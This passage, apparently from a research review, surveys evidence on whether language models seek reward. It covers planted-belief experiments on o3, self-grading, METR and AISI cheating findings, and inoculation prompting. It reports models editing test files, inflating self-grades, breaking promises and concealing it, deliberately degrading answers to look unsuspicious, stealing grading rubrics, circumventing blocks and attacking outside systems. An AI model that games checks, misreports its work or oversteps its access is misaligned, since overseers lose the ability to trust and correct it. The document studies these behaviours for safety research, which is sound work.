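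A harder test used two models that Redwood Research had independently trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. During training, the models learned that they could pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly the models' beliefs about the grader affected their use of comprehensions, averaging the effect over the three opposing parties.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
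|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research had already noticed that the gpt-oss model took to hacking faster and reasoned about reward more openly, which matches the larger increase.

The planted documents did not mention editing tests, so a model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to change how it builds lists. Reward hacking therefore seems to have taught the gpt-oss model a more general interest in what the grader rewards. This matters for premise 3 (motivation), because such an interest could lead a model to strategies that training had never reinforced.

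The further training on documents changed the hacking. Afterwards, the gpt-oss hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts at a hackable task, no more often than the original model. But it passed a deliberately impossible test, which contradicted another test, in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original model. It passed by writing a special case into its program. When the researchers asked it in a plain chat which style users preferred, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 samples, typically because it tried to search for a repository or website that was not there.

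### How the preference changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training that the metagaming study covered. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and ran them on 14 coding evaluations.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three opposing parties. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so training had not just made o3 more responsive to preferences in general. The researchers estimated the probability that each average grader gap had grown, given sampling noise, and all three estimates rounded to 100%.

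The increase was clear on the short Python tasks, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 17%. The researchers do not know why. Across ten further tasks, which included falsifying a compliance report and disabling a monitor, the estimate was above 95% in 20 of the 30 comparisons that involved the grader.

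### Promises that depend on the grader

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task. To get the necessary rights, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking the promise.

Some copies of the model trained on documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Other copies trained on documents in which these two preferences were swapped. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise and the log-odds gap calculated from those rates.

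| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the model believed that the grader rewarded completion: about twice as high for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. The researchers found the same pattern in a second evaluation, where the model suffers negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

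The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty led it to keep its promise, even though the same documents said the leadership preferred completion. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length and so make it more salient.

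In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint remembered that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it could not do the task, but reasoned that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down. So it made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user.

A model that only wanted to finish the user's task would also break the promise, but its beliefs about the grader should not then make a difference of 78 points. A better alternative explanation is that the model treats the grader as an official statement of what OpenAI wants, and so is deferring to an authority rather than seeking reward. The documents describe an OpenAI grader, and in earlier experiments, versions of gpt-oss-120b often gave that grader priority because they ranked OpenAI's policies above users' requests. Setting the grader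 against OpenAI's own leadership makes this explanation less likely, but a model could still think that what a company rewards is better evidence of what it wants than what its executives say.

### Caring about the grader or remembering it

The measurement works only if the model remembers what it read. When asked directly, all four checkpoints could recall the grader's preferences, and they could recall the other parties' preferences nearly as well. They did so much less consistently during tasks. On the original four coding evaluations, the o3 checkpoints hardly ever mentioned the preferences of users, leadership or EU law in their reasoning. They mentioned the grader's preference more often, and the late checkpoint generally did so more than the early one.

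This could produce a gap without a motive, because a model that remembers only one party's preference may follow it just because it recalls no other. To check, Højmark and colleagues looked only at samples in which the model recalled the documents correctly. The grader's average advantage over each opposing party still grew, with an estimated probability of at least 99.7% in each case. But on the ten added tasks, this filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, and for several tasks it kept none. It also accepted samples in which the model recalled only the grader's side, so it did not fully remove the problem.

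A model may recall some facts less reliably because of what it cares about. After training on documents about both EU law and the leadership's preference, the version of gpt-oss-120b that pleased the leadership correctly recalled what the law required only 27% of the time. When it trained on the EU documents alone, it recalled the rule every time, so the documents were evidently easy enough to learn, but the leadership's preference interfered with recall of the rule. A reward-seeking o3 would presumably also think of the grader first. If so, its better recall of the grader is part of the reward-seeking motive rather than a rival explanation for its behaviour, although the experiment cannot show that this happened.

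Several simpler explanations fit the results less well. The grader's advantage grew even when the researchers compared samples with similar amounts of reasoning. The late checkpoint found the documents less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was small for every party. The researchers also scanned about 80,000 transcripts from all the models and confirmed only one in which a model questioned whether the planted information was a red herring. The scan could find only doubts that a model wrote down.

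The results come from a single training run of one model family, and the checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the released o3. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, very different from a project lasting days. The researchers also had to revise their documents repeatedly before the method worked. If the method found no gap in a new model, they could not tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed. A future model might also notice that someone had planted its beliefs and hide its response.

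### An instruction against a hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an experiment in which the prompt contains both a user's request for one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint that the other kind will score higher. The main measure is how often the model follows the hint.

The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. This held when the researchers reworded the instructions, and the behaviour was consistent when they renamed the "reward" field. When they encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be extremely hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

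A model might follow such a hint because it thinks the prompt is a puzzle and the hint is the real instruction, so the researchers made their wishes increasingly explicit. They told the model that this was a test for reward hacking, then added that following the hint would be misaligned, and finally said that they did not want that behaviour. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time.

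The researchers also tried threats of detection. Stating a probability that someone would audit the answer had some effect, but the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt made detection almost certain. Announcing that people would review the reasoning of every attempt that used the hint did not stop it either. The checkpoint often treated the threat as a bluff, for example on the grounds that the dataset would be too large for anyone to check.

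These results seem to show a model that wants reward and underestimates the risk, since a reward maximiser that expected a penalty would have stopped. But like other tests that rely on the prompt, they depend on how the model interprets it. For example, the model often reasoned that the developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough to use the hint. An OpenAI collaborator on the other o3 studies, who wrote the post, warns that the results mostly show which interpretation the model favours. Telling the model that odd numbers lead to shutdown, for instance, would not make it believe so.

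The experiment with planted beliefs does not have this weakness, and its results point in the same direction. But both experiments use checkpoints from the same training run, so their agreement is not evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The author thinks the released o3 followed the hint less partly because it had become better at recognising traps, but has not tested this directly.

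### A model taught what its reward model likes

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model to exploit its grader and then tested whether others would notice. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model learned what reward models prefer from invented documents, and then acted on those preferences.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives more detail about a version built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The preferences are fictional biases in reward models. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so, and further training taught it never to admit this when asked directly. Because the biases are invented, an outsider reading its answers cannot tell which features are there to please the reward model. Standard auditing techniques detected the behaviour 0% of the time.

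Marks and colleagues ran an *auditing game* in which teams used various tools to look for the hidden objective without being told what it was. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams found it. Skilled investigators can therefore uncover a motive that direct questions do not reveal, at least when they know there is something to look for.

The experiment is strong evidence that a language model can know what its grader rewards, act on that knowledge and deny doing so. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers taught this one to exploit the biases and conceal them.

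### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting gave models direct control of their reward signal. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They scored each summary by how much wording it shared with a reference summary.

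Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In the control condition, the model's reward was its true score on the task. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was its reward. Training lasted 500 rounds.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition quickly rose to about 0.95, while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade exceeded the true score by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflated grades earned no reward. So more than half of the inflation on this task was ordinary overconfidence, and the remaining 0.37 or so came from making the reward depend on the grade.

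Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate more when it is unclear what a good answer looks like. But a grade cannot go above 1, so a model that usually gets the task right can inflate its grades less. Mistral, for example, had an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in the selfgrade condition, so its inflation could be at most 0.25.

The models in the honest and selfgrade conditions received the same prompts, which did not indicate whether a model's grade counted. A model therefore could not have worked out from the prompt that inflating its grade would increase its reward in only one condition. The difference between the models must have come from the training updates, as in Leo Gao's account of how tampering can arise, so premise 3 need not be true of these models.

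It is also unsurprising that Llama did not learn to summarise, because its reward did not depend on the quality of its summaries. A follow-up experiment could train a model on its own grades and then give it a new task where a different action controlled the reward. If the model took that action, it would have learned more than to write high numbers.

### A curriculum that led towards tampering

In an earlier paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether small forms of gaming lead to larger ones. They trained a version of Claude on a curriculum that began with sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear, and led step by step towards a task in which the model could edit its own reward function.

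The model very rarely changed its reward function. Alex Turner puts the figure at 8 of about 33,000 trials, or 0.02%, and even a count several times higher would be far below 1%. Turner thinks this supports his view, because the model almost always left the reward function alone even though the function was clearly broken and the model had been nudged towards changing it.

The rate of 8 in 33,000 is good evidence that the model did not reliably want to raise its reward signal, but weaker evidence that tampering will stay rare if training continues. At that rate, a training run of a million attempts would contain about 240 edits that the updates could reinforce.

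### Turner's test for a reward optimiser

Turner has specified what a published result would have to show to prove him wrong. Given a choice between completing the task and getting a higher reward signal without completing it, the system must choose the higher signal more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from telling the system to maximise reward or training it on examples of doing so. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count, because the system must try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

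| Experiment | Prefers reward to the task? | From standard reinforcement learning? | Tries to influence the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with planted beliefs | Unclear, because breaking the promise also completed the task | Mostly, although the beliefs were planted | No |
| o3 with a conflicting hint | Sometimes, on one kind of task | Yes | No |
| Redwood Research's reward hackers | Yes, on some coding tasks | Arguably, on tasks that allowed hacking | Yes, by editing test files |
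| Model taught its reward model's biases | Not tested in this form | No | No |
| Models that grade themselves | High reward for poor summaries, but no forced choice | Yes | Yes, by inflating grades |
| Curriculum towards tampering | Very rarely | Partly, since the curriculum encouraged it | Yes, in a few trials |

No experiment meets all of the conditions. The self-grading models changed their own reward signal without being told to, and Turner's definition does not require a system to have a concept of reward. But the models could give themselves a top grade and still do the task well, so they never had to choose between the two. Their behaviour also came from a few narrow tasks in which writing a grade was part of the task.

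Redwood Research's models arguably come closest to pursuing reward itself. They altered the files that determined their score, and the gpt-oss version later became much more sensitive to the grader's preferences in code that had nothing to do with tests. But there is no evidence that they would choose reward over the task in most situations, including outside programming. People may disagree about whether editing a test file counts as influencing the reward signal. Editing it does if the file is part of the reward function, but a model could also edit the file just to make the tests pass.

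Turner also makes a stricter prediction about where such behaviour would come from. To disprove it, researchers would need further evidence that the model was not acting out stories about AI systems that crave reward. They could, for example, repeat the result with a model that had never read about AI. None of these experiments did this.

The late o3 checkpoint supports premise 3 more than it supports the claim Turner is testing, because its beliefs about the grader clearly influenced whether it kept its promises. A coding agent could satisfy premise 3 on every task and still not count as a reward optimiser under Turner's test if it gamed the tests but never touched the scoring file.

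## What frontier models do when they can exploit the scorer

Outside evaluators have found that many leading models cheat on tasks with exploitable scorers, even when the prompt asks them not to. Their tests bear mainly on premise 5 (no brake), because they show what does and doesn't restrain a model that has found a hack.

### Asking a model not to cheat

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, reported in June 2025 that recent models were hacking its tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints a table from that report which compares several prompts.

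| What METR added to the prompt | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to approaches that whoever wrote the task probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A request to avoid shortcuts, because the work would help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The round percentages suggest that METR made about 20 attempts with each prompt. If so, 80% is 16 attempts and 70% is 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. The table therefore doesn't establish that any of the requests reduced the hacking, or that the first one increased it, but none of them came close to stopping it.

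The model may have misunderstood what METR wanted. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an independent test of this with OpenAI's o3. Its author gave o3 ten runs at one of METR's tasks, which asks for a faster version of a script that fine-tunes a language model. An automated judge marked all ten runs as hacking. The author suspected that o3 did not understand the task. However, o3 wrote "There's a hack" and "Real training is unnecessary for scoring", so it could distinguish doing the training from satisfying the scorer. It might still have thought that satisfying the scorer was the job.

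More recent agents also ignore such requests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. In half the runs, the prompt included an instruction not to rely on strategies that would limit how well the solution generalised. The instruction did not reliably reduce hacking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 percentage points more often with it than without it. Across all models and prompts, the judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions.

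### Why the rates vary

Hacking was much rarer in other tests. According to *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, METR found hacks in 18 of 789 samples (2.3%) from OpenAI's GPT-5. On *EvilGenie*'s own unambiguous problems, the rate was 0.7%.

When hacks are rare, most of the samples an automated judge flags can be honest. *EvilGenie* reports that METR's judging missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest samples. With 18 hacks among 789 samples, a judge with those error rates would catch 15 hacks and raise about 35 false alarms, so people still have to read the transcripts it flags.

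*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, warns that METR's rates are specific to its tasks and to the software that runs the agents. The rates also don't separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of its training or prompts. The survey recommends that researchers report whether a model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how they decided what counted as a hack, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

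The variation may arise partly because a hack gains little when honest work already scores well. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman (2026) in which models that did not hack standard tasks sometimes did so when the tasks were made harder. In *BAITBENCH*, hacking became less common as the datasets grew, probably because genuine patterns were easier to find in larger datasets.

But agents sometimes hack less when honest work cannot succeed. In *BAITBENCH*, judges found hacking in 82.5% of decisions on a task where training and test data shared entities, and in 72.5% on a task with near-duplicates across the two. They found it in only 16.3% on a classification task with no real signal to learn, where no honest method could beat chance. The shortcut in that task may have been harder to find, or the agents may have been more willing to report that the data contained no pattern.

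A more capable model can find more hacks, but it can also solve more tasks without them, and studies differ on which effect is larger. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found more hacking in more capable models, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models. Rogero argues that the hacks have also become more sophisticated, as we would expect from premise 4 (search).

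These studies also count different things as hacking. Cursor used a model to audit 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at a software benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. This makes the benchmark a poor measure of skill. But the behaviour is not necessarily bad outside a test, because someone with a real bug might be happy for an agent to find an existing fix.

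### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon that METR could not measure

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to disrupt METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run with the same agent software (METR, 2026).

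METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. Sol tried to reveal a hidden test suite in one task and extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to another. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
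|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR discards the six attempts, the rate is 50% but is based on only four tasks. Sol's cheating left METR with no usable data for several of its most informative long tasks.

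Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It believed Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

Sol cheated despite the task's rules, which supports premise 5. But METR notes that the wording of the task and the prompts in its agent software can also affect how often a model cheats. METR was mainly testing Sol's capabilities, so it did not try to isolate Sol's motives.

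### Is visible cheating a reassuring sign?

METR argues that Sol's fairly open misbehaviour is reassuring in one respect. OpenAI detected and reported these problems, which suggests that it would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR gives some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against Sol's chain of thought. Rogero describes a study by Baker and colleagues (2025), which found that penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can teach it to hide its reasoning while it keeps hacking.

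METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that Apollo Research found Sol far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to say that it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down.

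METR's argument therefore works better for detecting crude cheating than for ruling out subtle cheating. It is also not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any conclusions.

### Models that recognise cheating and do it anyway

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The rules state which systems the model may attack and which methods it may use. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time, although nobody had prompted it to.

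AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat. It infers that the details of each model's training, including alignment training, strongly influence the behaviour. This is encouraging for developers who want to train models not to cheat, but every model AISI tested still attempted to cheat sometimes.

In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage. Premise 5 would predict this persistence from an agent with no honest way to succeed, but the case doesn't show whether the model wanted a high score or just to finish the task.

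When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the act was permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. But misunderstanding cannot explain every case, because some models considered in their chain of thought whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

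Many others wrote nothing about the cheating action. By contrast, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the hacking episodes in his benchmark, which he took as suggesting that models often regard exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If he is right, a general aversion to cheating would not be enough to prevent such exploits, because the model would also have to recognise that a particular exploit is cheating.

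Models also cheat outside tests. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of people using coding agents and found many cases where agents overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article about a METR report from May 2026, says METR documented 44 incidents of misconduct by agents, including cheating and overreaching. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

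### Planning around the scorer

Most of the cheating described so far could come from a model that tries to complete the task by whatever means work. Some models also plan their actions based on how they expect a scorer or reviewer to respond.

Højmark and colleagues recount one such case from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a solution it had deliberately made worse, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

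A reward maximiser could reason in the same way. Suppose a perfect answer scores 1.0 but has a 30% chance of being thrown out, while a slightly worse answer scores 0.9 with a 5% chance. The expected scores are 0.70 and about 0.86, so the maximiser would submit the worse answer. The chance of inspection changes which dishonest answer the model gives, but doesn't make it answer honestly. The coding agent could do the equivalent by special-casing nine tests and deliberately failing the tenth.

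This makes detection a less reliable deterrent than it first appears. If reviewers look only for implausibly high scores, a model may learn to aim a little lower. Checking how it obtained its answer would remove more of the incentive to exploit the scorer. But the Mythos episode is a single case, and other motives could explain it, such as caring about getting work accepted without caring about the score itself.

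In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason the agents gave in their chains of thought was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

This incident is some of the strongest evidence for premise 3 (motivation) outside a controlled experiment, because the agents treated information about the scorer as worth pursuing. However, the full five-premise argument also predicts that a reflective system will adopt strategies that training has never rewarded. Rogero notes that OpenAI had been training its models while they exploited its internal systems, which would have reinforced such behaviour. The incident therefore can't show that the agents would have acted this way through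 foresight alone.

### Habits or pursuit of the grader's approval?

Researchers and users disagree about what motives to infer from such conduct. Some think reinforcement learning has mostly left models with fixed habits that helped in training and now appear whether or not they are useful. Others think models adapt their behaviour to whatever they believe the grader will approve.

Training can produce habits. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to OpenAI's explanation, as summarised by Rogero, a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to text that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on text from the resulting ones, which spread the habit. A request for a recipe gives ChatGPT no reason to think that mentioning a goblin will raise its score.

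Those who favour habit as an explanation argue that it also accounts for much of the misconduct people see in everyday coding. For example, a model may exaggerate how well its work has gone. If a user explains that they dislike this and would rather hear about failures, the model readily agrees but carries on exaggerating. A model trying to please the user, or even a careless judge who shared the user's preferences, should have changed its behaviour after the explanation.

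They also argue that a model that pursued reward in every conversation would be much harder to use than current models. It would waste time on strategies that worked in training but obviously cannot work for a real user. In their experience, models have instead become better at tasks such as software design, where a program cannot easily check the quality of the result.

People on the other side reply that this last argument underestimates what developers can grade. A language model can score software design against a list of criteria, so improvement there may come from reward too. They add that users see reward hacking fairly regularly in ordinary coding, and that nobody claims models do it all the time. They also cite the experiments with planted beliefs, in which o3's willingness to keep a promise depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

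Proponents of the habit explanation accept those experiments. They regard habits and flexible pursuit of reward as different phenomena, and think the misconduct they see in everyday use is mostly habit. Højmark and colleagues also accept that a model may seek reward only in some contexts, so the two sides now disagree mainly about how often and where each kind of behaviour occurs.

A model's response to a changed situation is better evidence of why it cheats than how often it cheats. METR's prompts asked the model not to hack but left the scorer unchanged. A model that hacked out of habit would continue to hack, and so would a model that pursued the score and expected the hack to work. The high rates of hacking in METR's table therefore do not favour either explanation.

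Closing a loophole is more revealing, because a fixed habit should lead a model to repeat the blocked action or give up. Rogero describes several models that looked for another route:

- When the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.
- Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a METR benchmark called MirrorCode, and tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric.
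- On a web-search test, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the encoded answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

A simple habit such as "return the values the test expects" cannot explain this behaviour. A broader habit might, since training could reinforce a general tendency to look for answers wherever they are. The model would then vary how it gets an answer without adjusting to what any particular grader rewards.

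It could also be flexible in pursuit of the task. Participants in the dispute mention reports that Claude broke into a user's password manager to check something the user asked about, and that Sol bypassed a website's bot protection to collect a list of children's comics. Neither request came with an obvious score. Both models seem to have been trying to finish the job and to have given too little weight to what they were allowed to do. Premise 3 would be false in these cases, although the conduct would still be unwanted.

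The Mythos case is harder to explain this way, because a degraded answer completes the task no better than a perfect one. Degrading the answer makes sense only if the model cares how someone will judge it. Of the cases from frontier models, this one and the Hugging Face incident best support the view that models flexibly pursue approval, but both occurred in settings with an explicit score.

Another participant suggests that a single disposition could produce both good and bad behaviour. When a model can easily guess what the grader checks, it exploits those checks. When the grading is complicated and the prompt resembles real work, guessing is hard, so the easiest way to score well is to do what the user wants. On this view, developers could reduce hacking by making their graders less predictable. If hacking is instead a fixed habit, changing the graders in later tests would make little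 difference, and developers would have to train the habit away.

### Does learning to hack lead to other misconduct?

Premise 5 depends partly on a model's other motives, such as honesty or respect for its developers' wishes. If learning to hack weakens those motives, each successful hack in training could make the next one more likely.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether reward hacking leads to emergent misalignment, which is broad misconduct that develops after a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

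Developers who rely on chats to check whether a model is safe could see good behaviour and conclude that the training had worked, while the same model continued to sabotage work as an agent.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that the spread occurs because models come to treat passing the grader as separate from doing the task. If the coding agent writes a lookup table while thinking "the user wants a real fix, but this will pass", the update strengthens its willingness to disregard the user, which could affect its behaviour on tasks that have no tests.

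OpenAI got a different result in the metagaming study when it ran some of the evaluations from MacDiarmid and colleagues' paper on checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. It found no misaligned answers or reasoning, although the same checkpoints falsified logs in other scenarios.

This is weak evidence against the Anthropic result, because o3 very rarely succeeded at reward hacking throughout that part of its training. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what happens after a model learns to hack successfully, and these checkpoints may have had little opportunity to learn that. The o3 result does show that a model can think about its grader more and more without becoming broadly malicious.

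The low rate also makes it harder to explain o3's conduct on METR's task as a habit. If hacks rarely succeeded in training, the updates would have reinforced few of them, yet the released o3 hacked in all ten runs of the independent test. But the rate covers only hacks that OpenAI observed during one part of o3's training, and o3 could have picked up the habit at another stage.

How readily reward hacking generalises from one problem to another also depends on the model. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing reward hacking through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The researchers suspect this was because Qwen 3 models tend not to transfer hacking from one coding problem to another. When they trained models on examples instead, OpenAI's gpt-oss models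 generalised hacking to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

This fits the earlier finding that training on hackable tasks made gpt-oss-120b far more responsive to a grader's preferences than it made Kimi K2.5. But both comparisons concern hacking or interest in the grader, and neither shows that a model that readily learns new hacks is also more likely to lie or sabotage research.

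### Permitting the hack during training

Developers could prevent the spread by removing every exploit from training, but this is rarely feasible, and more capable models find exploits that their developers missed. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to hack during training, can limit the damage from the exploits that remain.

Suppose the coding agent's prompt says, "For this exercise, pass the tests however you like." The agent writes a lookup table and scores ten. The training update still makes the lookup table more likely, but the thoughts it strengthens are more like "the user said this was fine" than "I can get away with this". The reward function is the same, and the agent can still pass the tests without a real fix, but the permission changes what hacking implies about the agent's attitude to the people it works for.

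Rogero describes inoculation prompting as one of the more successful ways to reduce the misconduct that follows from hacking. It also lets developers see which training tasks can be exploited, since the model has no reason to hide its hacking. But researchers have a limited understanding of why it works, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only as one of several layers of defence.

The misconduct may still be there but appear only in certain situations. *Conditional Misalignment* (Jan Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which Rogero and Højmark and colleagues both cite on the method's limits, found that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. For example, a model might behave well on standard evaluations but misbehave when a prompt resembles those it saw while learning to hack.

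Inoculation prompting also does less to reduce hacking itself than to reduce its side effects. After training, the coding agent can write lookup tables and has earned high scores with them. It may still use them for a real customer unless it has learned to hack only with permission. The model in METR's 2025 comparison hacked in at least 70% of attempts even when METR asked it not to, so developers would need to test the agent with the permission removed and the exploit still available.
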